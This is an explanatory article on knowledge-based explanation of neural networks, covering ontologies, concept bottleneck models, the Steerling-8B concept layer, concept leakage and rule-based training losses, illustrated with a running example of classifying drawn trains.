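# Knowledge-based explanation of neural networks: ante hoc, white-box and black-box methods and their limits

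## What a knowledge-based explanation is and how the methods are sorted

Knowledge-based explanation is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. It explains the behaviour of neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples, using the named properties, rules, definitions and known relations that people already use to describe the subject. For a network that classifies medical scans, such an explanation would mention findings and risk factors, whereas most other methods would highlight pixels or rank numbers.

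Expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s reasoned from rules that people wrote by hand, and MYCIN, a medical one, could show a doctor which rules led to its diagnosis. Neural networks later did far better on images, speech and text because they learn from raw data, but they have no such rules to show. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, July 2026), a review of 273 studies, traces how researchers returned to rules, logic and named concepts after pixel maps left users unsatisfied.

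### From pixels to an answer

A small example illustrates most of the ideas. In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (2021), De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained networks to classify simple drawings of trains. A wagon can be long or short, have single or double walls, and hold circles, other shapes or nothing. One network decides whether a train is "type A". A train is type A if it has a wagon with a circle inside and a wagon with double walls, or if none of its wagons holds any shape. The network learned from 25,000 labelled pictures, without being given this definition, and it classifies about 99% of new pictures correctly.

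The picture enters the network as a grid of numbers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results together with a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for *f* keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The result *a* is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The early layers apply the same small set of weights to each patch of the picture, so each neuron responds to a pattern in one patch. Later layers combine these responses. The last neuron outputs a number between 0 and 1, and a high number means type A. Training adjusts the weights slightly, many thousands of times, to reduce the errors on the example pictures, and nobody ever assigns a meaning to a weight or an activation.

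Anyone who has the network's file can follow this computation exactly, but doing so won't help them understand the prediction. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, remarks that one could explain any prediction by writing out the full chain of functions, but no human would find that useful. In the type A network, the final layers alone involve 10,480 activations. A reader can't interpret these one by one either, because neural networks mostly use distributed representations. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, distinguish these, in which a single number means almost nothing without its neighbours, from local representations, in which each number measures one identifiable thing.

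The usual remedy is a heat map, which scores each pixel by its influence on the output. If the map for a type A train highlights the second wagon, the user knows where to look but cannot tell whether the wagon matters for its circle, its double walls or its length. Some reasons also have no location. For example, a train can be type A because its wagons are empty, and a missing shape has no pixels to highlight.

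Lists of importance weights have a different problem, which Camburu illustrates with a toy program that scores film reviews. The program returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" therefore scores 0.7. One standard method, Shapley values, averages what each word adds to the score across all combinations of the other words, and gives 0.4 to "nice" and 0.3 to "good". Another method looks for the smallest set of words that is enough to produce the same score, and returns "nice" alone. Both results are correct, since the methods measure different things, but both are less informative than the program's own rule, which takes four short lines and also gives the score of every other review.

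### Concepts, ontologies and knowledge graphs

A concept is a property with a name people understand, such as "has a passenger car", that an input may or may not have. An explanation's concept vocabulary is the set of concepts it can use, and this choice determines its level of detail. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite chose to explain how a train is classified in terms of wagons, the level at which people would normally discuss trains, rather than lines, squares and circles. In their drawings, a passenger car is any wagon with at least one circle inside, a freight wagon holds shapes other than circles, and a reinforced car has double walls.

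An ontology is a formal list of the classes and relations of a domain, with axioms from which a program can reason. Because it connects concepts, it can support an argument that a bare list cannot. Most ontologies are based on a description logic, one of a family of logics that build new classes from existing ones with "and" (⊓), "or" (⊔), "not" (¬), "some" (∃) and "all" (∀). The sign ⊑ means that every member of the class on the left belongs to the class on the right, and ≡ means that the two classes have the same members. Three axioms from the published train ontology cover type A.

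| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| ∃has.ReinforcedCar ⊓ ∃has.PassengerCar ⊑ WarTrain | A train with a reinforced car and a passenger car is a war train. |
| EmptyTrain ≡ ∀has.(EmptyWagon ⊔ Locomotive) ⊓ ∃has.EmptyWagon | An empty train has at least one empty wagon, and nothing but empty wagons and locomotives. |
| TypeA ≡ WarTrain ⊔ EmptyTrain | Type A trains are the war trains and the empty trains. |

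Axioms like these, which are about classes, make up the part of an ontology called the TBox. Facts about individual things go into the ABox. For example, the ABox might record that train 7, shown in a picture, has wagon 1, a passenger car, and wagon 2, a reinforced car. A reasoner, a program that derives consequences from axioms, then infers that train 7 is a war train and hence type A. The recorded facts and the two axioms used in the inference form a justification, a set of statements that implies the conclusion but would not if any one of them were removed.

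The axiom for war trains holds in only one direction. Any train with a reinforced car and a passenger car is a war train, but other kinds of war train are possible, so "type A" does not imply that a train has a reinforced car. Description logics also treat unrecorded facts as unknown, not false, so a reasoner can prove that a train is empty only if the knowledge base states that the list of its wagons is complete.

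A knowledge graph stores facts as entities joined by labelled relations, often with an ontology as its schema. The facts about train 7 would make a tiny one, with arrows labelled "has" joining the train to its wagons. Working knowledge graphs are very large and merge many sources. The name became popular after Google launched its Knowledge Graph in 2012, according to *Knowledge Graphs* (Mohamed, Farah and colleagues, 2025). Labels, rules, ontologies and knowledge graphs are all background knowledge, which is what people know about the domain apart from the training examples.

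The ontology justifies inferring type A from a reinforced car and a passenger car, but it does not show whether the network's computation depends on anything similar. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite acknowledge this, calling their justifications plausible accounts of how a network might have reached its output, not necessarily of how it did. They defend the approach by comparing an ontology to a coordinate system, since Cartesian and polar coordinates give different but equally good descriptions of the same geometric fact. The comparison is generous, because coordinates convert into each other without loss, whereas a vocabulary of wagons may lack a word for what the network relies on, such as something in the photographs used as backgrounds to the drawings.

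### Two questions and three families

The methods are sorted by whether the knowledge enters before or after training ends and, if it enters after, by what access the explainer has to the network.

Ante hoc methods bring the knowledge in before training ends and build the explanation into the network. For the trains, engineers could add a concept layer, train its units to represent "passenger car", "reinforced car" and so on, and make the classification depend on that layer. Or they could penalise the network during training whenever its outputs break an axiom. Either way, they must control the training, and the resulting network differs from the one they would otherwise have had.

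Post hoc methods explain a trained network without changing its computation, and they are sorted by the access they need. A white-box method uses activations, weights or gradients (how much the output changes when an internal value changes slightly). For example, an explainer might run several hundred pictures through the type A network, some with passenger cars and some without, record the activations, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to use them to distinguish the two groups. A black-box method uses only inputs and outputs. The explainer might submit a thousand pictures with known wagons, record the network's answers, and fit a decision tree to imitate those answers. The explainer could also erase the circle from one wagon and check whether the answer changes.

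Access to the network is hardly an issue for ante hoc methods, since whoever wants the explanation has to shape the network from the start. The methods therefore fall into three families rather than four. Camburu also applies the division by access mainly to post hoc methods.

Ante hoc methods can be used on a network already in service only if its owner is willing to retrain it. White-box methods need the network's file, which companies that sell access to a model often do not share. Black-box methods can be used almost anywhere, but Camburu warns that they may be less accurate because they can pick up correlations between inputs and outputs that do not reflect the network's inner workings.

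Explanations in all three families can be local or global. A local explanation concerns a single input (why is this train type A?), and a global one concerns the whole network (what makes any train type A for this network?). What a global explanation implies about a particular input may be wrong, because in practice a readable model can hardly reproduce every irregularity of a large network.

### Other ways of sorting

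Stan and colleagues divide the methods into extraction, injection and hybrids, according to the role of symbolic knowledge. Extraction derives rules, trees or other symbolic descriptions from a trained network. Injection uses symbolic knowledge to guide or constrain training. In a hybrid, a symbolic component takes part in the decision itself, as when a network recognises objects and a logic program reasons about them. Of the 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025, 79 (29%) are about extraction, 71 (26%) about injection and 123 (45%) about hybrids. Interest has moved towards injection and hybrids since 2020.

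Injection and most hybrids are ante hoc, so by a rough count 194 of the 273 studies, about 71%, build the knowledge in from the start. This figure describes research in highly ranked journals and conferences, not the systems companies use. It also depends on how reviewers define the categories. Ciatto and colleagues, who considered only extraction and injection, counted 132 extraction methods and 117 injection methods, a nearly even split.

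The scheme has two gaps for a prospective user. The extraction category does not separate methods that need the network's file from methods that don't. Injection also does not guarantee an explanation, because engineers can use rules to produce training labels and then deploy an ordinary network whose outputs come with no explanation. Stan and colleagues note this, and add that the strategies can be combined by injecting knowledge during training and extracting it afterwards.

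Rajabi and Etminani (2022), in *Knowledge-graph-based explainable AI*, sort 40 articles by the stage at which they use a knowledge graph. They found that 24 used one before modelling, nine during and eight after, with one article counted under both "before" and "during". Their "before" category covers work on the data alone, before any model is chosen, such as building a graph from a dataset, so it is not the same as ante hoc. Such work may well explain the data without making the network any less opaque.

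| Family | What the explainer needs | Stan and colleagues | Rajabi and Etminani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ante hoc | Control of the training | Injection, most hybrids | During; before, if the network learns from the graph |
| White-box | The network's inner numbers | Extraction | After |
| Black-box | Permission to submit inputs | Extraction | After |

### Clashing labels and borderline cases

"White-box" and "black-box" each have two meanings in this field. "White-box" can mean that the explainer has access to the inside of a model, or that the model itself is readable, as a small decision tree is. Schwalbe and Finzel (2023) reviewed more than 50 surveys to unify the terms in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, but even they use "black-box" in their introduction for models that people can hardly interpret and later for methods that need only inputs and outputs.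 The distinction matters because one can run a black-box method on a readable decision tree and a white-box method on an opaque network. From here on, both words refer to access.

"Model-agnostic" is also used inconsistently. Schwalbe and Finzel, like Camburu, treat it as a synonym for black-box. But one group of researchers who match hidden neurons to classes in an ontology call their method model-agnostic, even though it requires recording those neurons' outputs. Presumably they mean that it can be applied to many architectures. A reader who took the label in its usual sense would wrongly expect the method to work on a model available only through a web interface. The meaning of "interpretable by design" varies too. Stan and colleagues use it for models that are readable throughout, such as decision trees, while Schwalbe and Finzel reserve it for models that are only partly readable. Older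 papers on rule extraction use "pedagogical" for black-box, "decompositional" for white-box and "eclectic" for mixtures of the two.

Some methods are hard to classify under any terminology. DeepRED, a technique from 2016, works backwards through a network and fits decision trees between the outputs of successive layers. Schwalbe and Finzel class it as a mixture, since it uses the layers' outputs but not the full architecture. Judged by the access it needs, it is white-box, because it cannot run without the activations. CA-ILP first reads concepts from a network's intermediate outputs and then learns logical rules that imitate the classifier's decisions. Such a readable imitation, called a surrogate, is typical of black-box methods, but CA-ILP also needs access to the network's internals.

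Semantic Bottleneck Networks are harder to classify because they start from a trained network, as post hoc methods do. The method inserts a layer in which each dimension stands for a concept, then retrains the part of the network that follows. The resulting network computes its answers differently from the original, and the explanation holds only for the new network, so the method belongs with the ante hoc family.

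### Faithfulness, fidelity, intelligibility and usefulness

Explanations can be good in several largely unrelated ways. Suppose that every type A train in the training pictures happened to stand against a dark background, and that the network responds only to the darkness. An explainer then offers the rules of the ontology as an account of the network's behaviour.

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which a surrogate gives the same output as the network. If the rules and the network agree on 970 pictures out of 1,000, fidelity is 97%. Fidelity measures agreement with the network, not with the truth, so a high-fidelity surrogate copies the network's mistakes. In the invented case, fidelity would be very high as long as the test pictures shared the quirk of the training pictures, because selecting trains by the rules or by darkness would give the same trains.

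Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the network's computation depends on, and the rules here are not faithful at all. More pictures of the same sort would not reveal this, but an intervention would, such as putting a dark background behind a train that is not type A and checking the network's output. Much of the literature does not clearly distinguish faithfulness from fidelity. For instance, Stan and colleagues write that an extracted model should "faithfully reproduce" the network's decisions, which is a demand for fidelity.

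Camburu distinguishes faithfulness from correctness. An explanation is correct if it gives a valid argument for the answer, regardless of how the network reached it. The train rules are correct but unfaithful. An explanation can still be unfaithful when the network is built to produce it. Camburu tested a network that writes a sentence to justify each of its answers, and could make it produce explanations that contradicted one another. Such a contradiction means that either the sentences misdescribe the decision or the decision process is flawed, but it does not show which.

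An explanation is intelligible if people can understand it. The full chain of functions is perfectly faithful but quite unintelligible. Stan and colleagues point out that symbolic explanations can be unintelligible too, since intelligibility depends largely on the length of the rules, their logical form and the choice of names. DeepRED accepts networks of any depth, but only small networks yield rules short enough to serve as an explanation.

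The usefulness of an explanation depends on what people do with it once they have understood it. Michel--Delétie and Sarker, in *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, cite studies showing that explanations can improve the way novices work with an AI system, but do not necessarily do the same for experts. The studies also show that people who make decisions with an AI system can become faster but less accurate when it gives explanations, and that even an unhelpful explanation can make people accept a system more readily than they should. Stan and colleagues found few human-subject studies in the literature they reviewed.

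## Training a network to decide through named concepts

The most direct way to obtain an explanation in named concepts is to make a network compute the concepts first and derive its answer from them alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) gave this design its name and present form. The first part of the network, *f*, takes the input *x* and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each concept. The second part, *g*, takes only these scores and outputs the label, so the input can affect the label only through the concept scores.

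### Two losses and three training schemes

Engineers need training examples with two kinds of annotation: the correct label *y* and the correct values *c* of all the concepts. Training then reduces two losses, numbers that measure error. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, give the objective as a weighted sum:

L = L_label(g(f(x)), y) + λ · L_concept(f(x), c)

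The first term grows when the predicted label is wrong, and the second grows when the concept scores differ from the annotations. λ sets the weight of the concepts relative to the label.

In independent training, engineers train *f* on inputs and concept annotations, and *g* on the annotated concept values and the labels. Once the model is in use, *g* receives imperfect scores from *f*, which it was not trained on. In sequential training, engineers finish training *f* first and then train *g* on its scores, which lets *g* adjust to the typical errors. In joint training, they minimise the whole sum at once, so *f* is adjusted to fit the label as well as the concepts.

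Koh and colleagues tested the design on photographs of birds and on knee X-rays, where the network grades arthritis from concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. It predicted at least as well as an ordinary network on the X-rays but made somewhat more mistakes on the birds. On both, predictions improved when the researchers replaced wrong concept scores with the right values.

If *g* is linear, the explanation is a short sum. Take the type A trains again, with three concepts and some invented weights:

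s = 4 · passenger car + 4 · reinforced car + 8 · empty train − 6

The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns *s* into the probability of type A, which exceeds 50% whenever *s* is positive. These weights reproduce the definition because *s* is 2 for a passenger car and a reinforced car together, −2 for either alone, and at least 2 for an empty train. Suppose a smudge covers one of the double walls in a picture, so that *f* gives "reinforced car" a score of only 0.2.

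| | Weight | Score | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger car | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Reinforced car | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Empty train | 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Constant | | | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| Sum *s* | | | −1.6 | 1.6 |
| Probability of type A | | | 17% | 83% |

If a user can tell that the walls are double, they can set the score to 1, and the answer changes to type A without retraining. The contributions are the terms that *g* adds up, so the explanation of this last step is faithful by construction. It does not cover *f*, which remains an opaque network, so the table does not show why the score was 0.2.

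### Where the concepts come from

Annotating the concepts takes the most work. For three concepts, the 25,000 train pictures would need 75,000 values. A program can supply these values for computer-made drawings, but a specialist has to annotate X-rays. Sinha and Zhang regard this work as the reason such models are hard to scale.

Many researchers now let a language model write the concepts. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) calls these textual concepts. The language model describes each class, and a program extracts phrases from the description, such as "a bird with bright feathers" for a parrot. Another program converts each phrase into a list of numbers, and the classifier compares it with a similar list for the picture. The closeness of the match is the concept score. This takes much less work than labelling pictures by hand, but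 nobody has checked whether the phrase is true of any particular picture. And since the phrases come from descriptions of the classes, a high score for "bright feathers" may reflect little more than a general resemblance to parrots.

Engineers can also add a concept layer to an existing network, much as in Semantic Bottleneck Networks. They record the activations of its early layers on annotated examples, train a small layer to turn those activations into concept scores, and fit a new last layer to predict the labels from the scores. This saves most of the computation, but it works only if the activations contain the concepts in a usable form.

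### Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept layer

The largest application so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. Guide Labs, which built it, announced it in February 2026 in *Steerling-8B*, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) later described it in detail. Steerling writes by filling in hidden tokens (words or pieces of words) in blocks of 64, whereas most language models add one token at a time.

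A model that writes about any subject needs far more concepts than a bird classifier, and Madsen and colleagues found no suitable list, so they generated one automatically. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each passage with its subject, purpose, tone and minor details. For example, it tagged a passage about a video game with "gaming", "how-to" and "random-generation". This produced about 14 million distinct tags, which a program grouped by meaning into 80,000 clusters. The language model rated each cluster for coherence, and about 17,000 failed. It then named each remaining cluster and described it in a sentence. After several rounds of merging near-duplicates, the list had 33,732 concepts. Nearly all were subjects, with a small number for tone, references to demographic groups and safety.

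A smaller model then labelled all 11 billion passages of the training text with these concepts. Each label takes little compute but is imprecise. A language model rated the assigned concepts on a scale from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the passage), and the average was 2.94. Madsen and colleagues counted a rating of 2, which the rating instructions define as weakly present, as a success.

#### The three channels

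The concept layer sits just before the last layer, which turns a list of 4,096 numbers, *h*, into a score for every token the model could write. The module splits *h* into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is the sum of the named concepts' directions, each multiplied by the concept's current score. A concept's direction is its own list of 4,096 numbers. The second part, û, is a similar sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts, which are learned during training, much as a sparse autoencoder extracts features from a finished network. The residual ε is the remainder. Because the last layer is linear, each token's score splits into the same three parts, and k̂ contributes one term per named concept, as in the train example. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one prediction.

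The module is trained with four losses. The first rewards correct guesses of the hidden tokens, and the second compares the concept scores with the labels. A label records only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the model combines the scores of the hidden tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once, 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…. For example, scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 0.64. A hundred tokens with scores of 0.02 give 0.87, so a passage can count as containing a concept that no single token shows clearly. The third loss trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce the part of *h* that the correct named concepts leave out, and the fourth discourages overlap between the named and unnamed parts.

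The sum is exact only because ε is defined as the remainder, so random directions with their own remainder would also add up to *h*. Madsen and colleagues recognise that the decomposition would be practically empty if the residual dominated, so they measure the concepts' share of a token's score. They add up the absolute values of the named and unnamed contributions and divide by the total including the residual. The concepts' share is 87.6% in the base model and 89.3% after training to follow instructions. At the release, Guide Labs had reported a little over 84%.

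These figures combine the named and unnamed concept channels, so they don't show how much of a prediction the named concepts account for. A user told that concepts account for 89% of an answer could easily assume that those concepts have names. The share can also be high when the two channels cancel each other out. If the named part adds 5 to a token's score, the unnamed part subtracts 5 and the residual adds 1, the concepts' share is 10/11, or 91%, even though the final score equals the residual.

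The unnamed concepts also tend to be harder to understand. In Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, they mostly score 0.20 to 0.30 on a measure of coherence, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for named concepts, though the two groups overlap considerably.

Guide Labs found that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, which is better evidence that the model's output depends mostly on the concept channels. Leaving the residual out of training did much more harm. In a smaller trial, Madsen and colleagues trained one model with the residual and one without. The model without it chose the right continuation of a text about 31% of the time, compared with 36% for the other, on a test where guessing gives 25%.

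#### The human study

A language model can give a plausible name to a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues tested the library with people. In the first phase, nine participants saw only the most typical words for each of 100 concepts and had to name what the words had in common. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and mostly noise in 17%. In the second phase, eight participants rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by people averaged 3.50. Names of other, similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

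For these 34 concepts, about 0.1% of the library, the names therefore suit the words at least as well as human ones do. However, the participants judged words from the labelled text, not the behaviour of the trained model, so the study can't show that a unit in Steerling responds to what its name describes. To assess that, the researchers had a language model rate how well each concept's name fits the tokens that its direction promotes most. The average for the base model was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means a partial match and 4 means a good match with minor noise.

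#### The cost in performance

Madsen and colleagues consider Steerling competitive because it comes within about 10% of the average score of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. The 10% figure is roughly right for the base model, but the shortfall grows to about 26% after instruction training. The table gives average scores in per cent for the models they compared at both stages.

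| Model | Base model, seven tests | After instruction training, six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other models date from 2023 to early 2025, so even the best of them are well behind current systems. The gaps also combine the effect of the concept layer with the effects of less training and different data. To separate them, Madsen and colleagues trained families of small models on the same text with and without the module, and concluded that it imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. One reason to expect this is that the library's size is fixed, so the module's share of the parameters falls with scale, from about 89% in the smallest model to 4% in Steerling. But the largest of these runs used only about 1/250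 of Steerling's computation, so the penalty at Steerling's size is an extrapolation.

### How a score can carry more than its name

Any explanation through named concepts depends on each concept's score containing information about that concept only. When a score also contains other information, the problem is called leakage.

Suppose the engineers of the train model leave "empty train" out of the vocabulary and include "long wagon", which is irrelevant to type A. Two trains each have a long wagon but no passenger car or reinforced car. One is empty and therefore type A, while the other carries freight and is not type A. Both trains have the same value for every concept in the vocabulary, so *g* could not distinguish them if it received the true values.

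Joint training allows a way around this. For example, *f* can give "long wagon" a score of 0.9 for the empty train and 0.6 for the freight train. Both scores are correct if a score above 0.5 means "present". But *g* can then compute 20 · score − 15, which gives 3 for the first train and −3 for the second, or probabilities of 95% and 5% for type A. Both labels are now right, and concept accuracy is perfect, but the "long wagon" score also encodes the information that the first train is empty.

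Training favours this trick because it can lower the total loss. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69 per train, or 1.39 for the two, and the trick reduces this to 0.10. The concept loss rises by 0.41, because 0.6 is a less confident "present" than 0.9. With λ = 1 the total loss still falls, and it would do so for any λ up to about 3.2. With a larger λ, *f* could output 0.90 and 0.88 instead, which *g* could separate equally well with a weight of 300, and the concept loss would rise by only 0.02.

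Leakage can also make the model's answer wrong when a user corrects a concept score. Suppose a user sees that the freight train certainly has a long wagon and raises the score for that concept from 0.6 to 1. The sum becomes 5, and the model, which had classified the train correctly, now wrongly calls it type A with 99% confidence.

How much can leak depends on the training scheme. In joint training, the label loss pushes *f* to encode extra information about the label in the scores. Sequential training removes this pressure, but *g* can still exploit accidental patterns in the scores, for instance if *f* is less certain about long wagons when they are full. In independent training, *g* is trained on annotated zeros and ones, so it cannot learn to use the difference between 0.6 and 0.9.

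Madsen and colleagues describe leakage as a fault in a unit's name, not in its computed contribution. If a unit called "sports" also encodes gender, its contribution to the output is still exactly what the model computes, but the name leaves out part of what the unit encodes. The exact sums in Steerling therefore offer no protection against leakage.

### Experiments on leakage, image regions and corrections

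One test for leakage compares two classifiers, one that predicts the label from the true concept values and another that predicts it from the model's concept scores. If the scores allow better predictions than the true values could, they must contain information beyond those values. The test needs reliable concept annotations, and it can miss leakage when the concepts in the vocabulary already determine the label.

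Steerling offers indirect evidence. While training it, Madsen and colleagues often replaced the model's own named-concept scores with the annotated values before the last layer, so that training on the language task was less likely to give the scores a second meaning. In a smaller trial, they compared a model that continued to receive annotated values half the time with one that soon had to rely entirely on its own scores. The language model judge rated the match between names and promoted tokens at about 3.7 out of 5 in the first model and 2.6 in the second. Both models performed equally well on language tasks, so benchmark results alone would not have revealed that the second model's concepts matched their names less well. A good rating does not rule out leakage, however, because a concept can promote fitting tokens and still leak.

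Sinha and Zhang report that Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) had earlier found substantial leakage in jointly trained models, even after making the concepts statistically unrelated.

#### Looking in the right place

A concept score should depend on the part of the image where the concept is. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) tests this by altering regions of retinal photographs and measuring how the scores for concepts such as lesions and blood vessels change. It fits an ensemble of decision trees to predict these changes from the regions altered. The method was applied to concept scores from MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and from a model that links images with text. MedSAM's scores corresponded better to the right locations, but the other model did better on a faithfulness test for vessels and was more stable under some image defects. The fitted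 trees explained about 85% of the variation in MedSAM's responses, which measures only their fidelity to MedSAM. Neither model is a concept bottleneck model, though the method would work on one.

The results for actual bottleneck models are older and not encouraging. In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues used heat maps to trace concept scores back to pixels and found that the scores also depended on irrelevant areas such as the background. Sinha and Zhang describe a 2024 experiment in which Raman and colleagues covered the part of an image that contained a concept, and the models still produced scores for that concept.

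A score that persists when the concept is no longer visible may still be correct. If a bird's beak is hidden, its plumage may reveal the species and thus the likely shape of the beak. But a doctor who reads "bone spur: present" will assume the spur is visible in the X-ray, and will be misled if the model inferred it from other signs of advanced arthritis.

#### Whether corrections help

Most recent evidence from Steerling concerns steering, which is related to correction but not the same. To steer the model towards a concept, Madsen and colleagues add the concept's direction to the activations in several layers. They tried this on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model scored the text from 0 to 2 on how strongly the concept appeared and, separately, on how well the text read. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either is low.

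| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before further training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Before the further training, steering brought out the concept more strongly than a request in the prompt did, but it considerably reduced quality. Steering often had no effect on rarer concepts, and roughly a third never became active however strongly the researchers steered. The researchers then trained the model specifically to respond to steering and to use words typical of the concept. This raised the combined score, but only to the level the earlier model reached when prompted.

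Suppressing a concept also had side effects. When the researchers subtracted the direction for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because their vectors pointed the opposite way. To prevent this, the researchers now lower only the scores of tokens that the concept promotes.

These experiments show that the named directions influence the text. They don't test whether a user can fix a wrong answer by correcting a wrong concept score, a benefit Koh and colleagues had demonstrated on X-rays and birds. Sinha and Zhang treat how well human corrections work as an open question. They also describe attacks, first studied in 2023, in which tiny changes to an image remove or introduce concepts without changing the predicted label. A user could then spend time correcting concepts that had little to do with the answer.

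### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches *g*. The two trains with long wagons then become indistinguishable, which removes the hidden message and the accuracy that depended on it. The drop in accuracy at least reveals that the vocabulary lacks a concept. Rounding also discards uncertainty, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. It complicates joint training because a small change in a score usually has no effect after rounding, so there is no indication of which way to adjust it. Rounding does not completely prevent leakage either. A jointly trained *f* could still signal the label by marking a concept as present in the wrong pictures, although anyone with annotations could detect these concept errors.

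A related remedy is to train *g* on annotated values, as in independent training, but then *g* doesn't learn to handle the errors of *f*. As a compromise, Steerling's training starts with annotated values and gradually switches to the model's own scores. This requires concept annotations throughout most of the training, which was practical only because a machine had produced them.

Another approach is to give the extra information its own route, called a side channel. Sawada and Nakamura (2022) attributed leakage to a concept layer too small for everything the task requires, and added unnamed units. Havasi and colleagues (2022) let the last part of the model use the image as well as the concepts. In the train example, an unnamed unit could signal that a train is empty, so "long wagon" would no longer have to. However, part of the decision then has no explanation, and the user cannot correct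 that part. Correcting a named concept may also have no effect because the side channel outweighs it, and with a large enough side channel the network could ignore the named concepts. Madsen and colleagues limit this by randomly switching off the residual during training. This makes the model rely more on the two concept channels, but does not favour the named channel over the unnamed one.

Penalties are meant to keep the meanings separate. Steerling's fourth loss penalizes named and unnamed parts that rise and fall together. It detects only linear relationships, so it could miss an unnamed unit that responds to both very high and very low values of a named part. It also compares only the named part with the unnamed part, so it would not detect gender hidden inside "sports". The measured overlap fell from 1.91 to 1.55 during the later stage of base training but rose to 2.86 after instruction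 training, so named and unnamed contributions are less cleanly separated in the version that answers users' questions.

Other designs, such as GlanceNets and CoLiDR, first separate an image into statistically independent factors and then match the factors to concepts. This adds another model to train, and real concepts are seldom independent. Sinha and Zhang compared ten designs and credited four with preventing leakage. They credited none with all six properties they looked for, which included robustness to small changes and a response to the right parts of the image.

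Dependence between concepts also complicates corrections. In a basic concept bottleneck model, correcting one concept's score does not change the others. If a user sets "passenger car" to 1, "empty train" may stay at 0.9, although both cannot be true of the same train. An ordinary concept layer cannot express that one concept excludes another, but some newer designs capture such connections by arranging concepts in hierarchies or decision trees.

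## Training a network with rules and ontologies

A rule can state that a train with a passenger car is not empty. Rules could also reduce annotation work. If engineers supply the definition of type A along with the labelled pictures, the network might learn which trains have passenger cars without separate annotations for them, since only some combinations of concepts fit each label. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) note in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that most networks of this kind learn from labels alone.

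Engineers can put the rules into the loss, into a reasoning layer placed after the concepts, or into the structure and training signal of the network. Ciatto and colleagues describe this injection of rules as a way to control a network rather than inspect it. The information a user can get from the trained network depends on where the rules were added.

### A rule as a penalty

Take the rule that a train with a passenger car and a reinforced car is type A, and a picture with the label "not type A". Suppose the network gives "passenger car" a score of 0.9 and "reinforced car" a score of 0.8. If these are independent probabilities, both cars are present with probability 0.72, which would break the rule. The semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds:

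semantic loss = −log(1 − 0.9 · 0.8) = −log 0.28 = 1.27

With several rules, the probability is a sum over all combinations of concepts that satisfy every rule. Training adds this loss, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the ordinary loss for wrong labels.

Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. One common version computes "not a" as 1 − a, "a and b" as a · b, and "a or b" as a + b − a · b. The rule then has a truth degree of 0.28 for this picture, and the penalty is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72.

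| Passenger car | Reinforced car | Truth of the rule | Semantic loss | Fuzzy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 1.27 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Lowering either score removes most of the penalty. If the picture shows a passenger car and no double walls, only the change in the second row is correct, but the rule gives no reason to prefer it.

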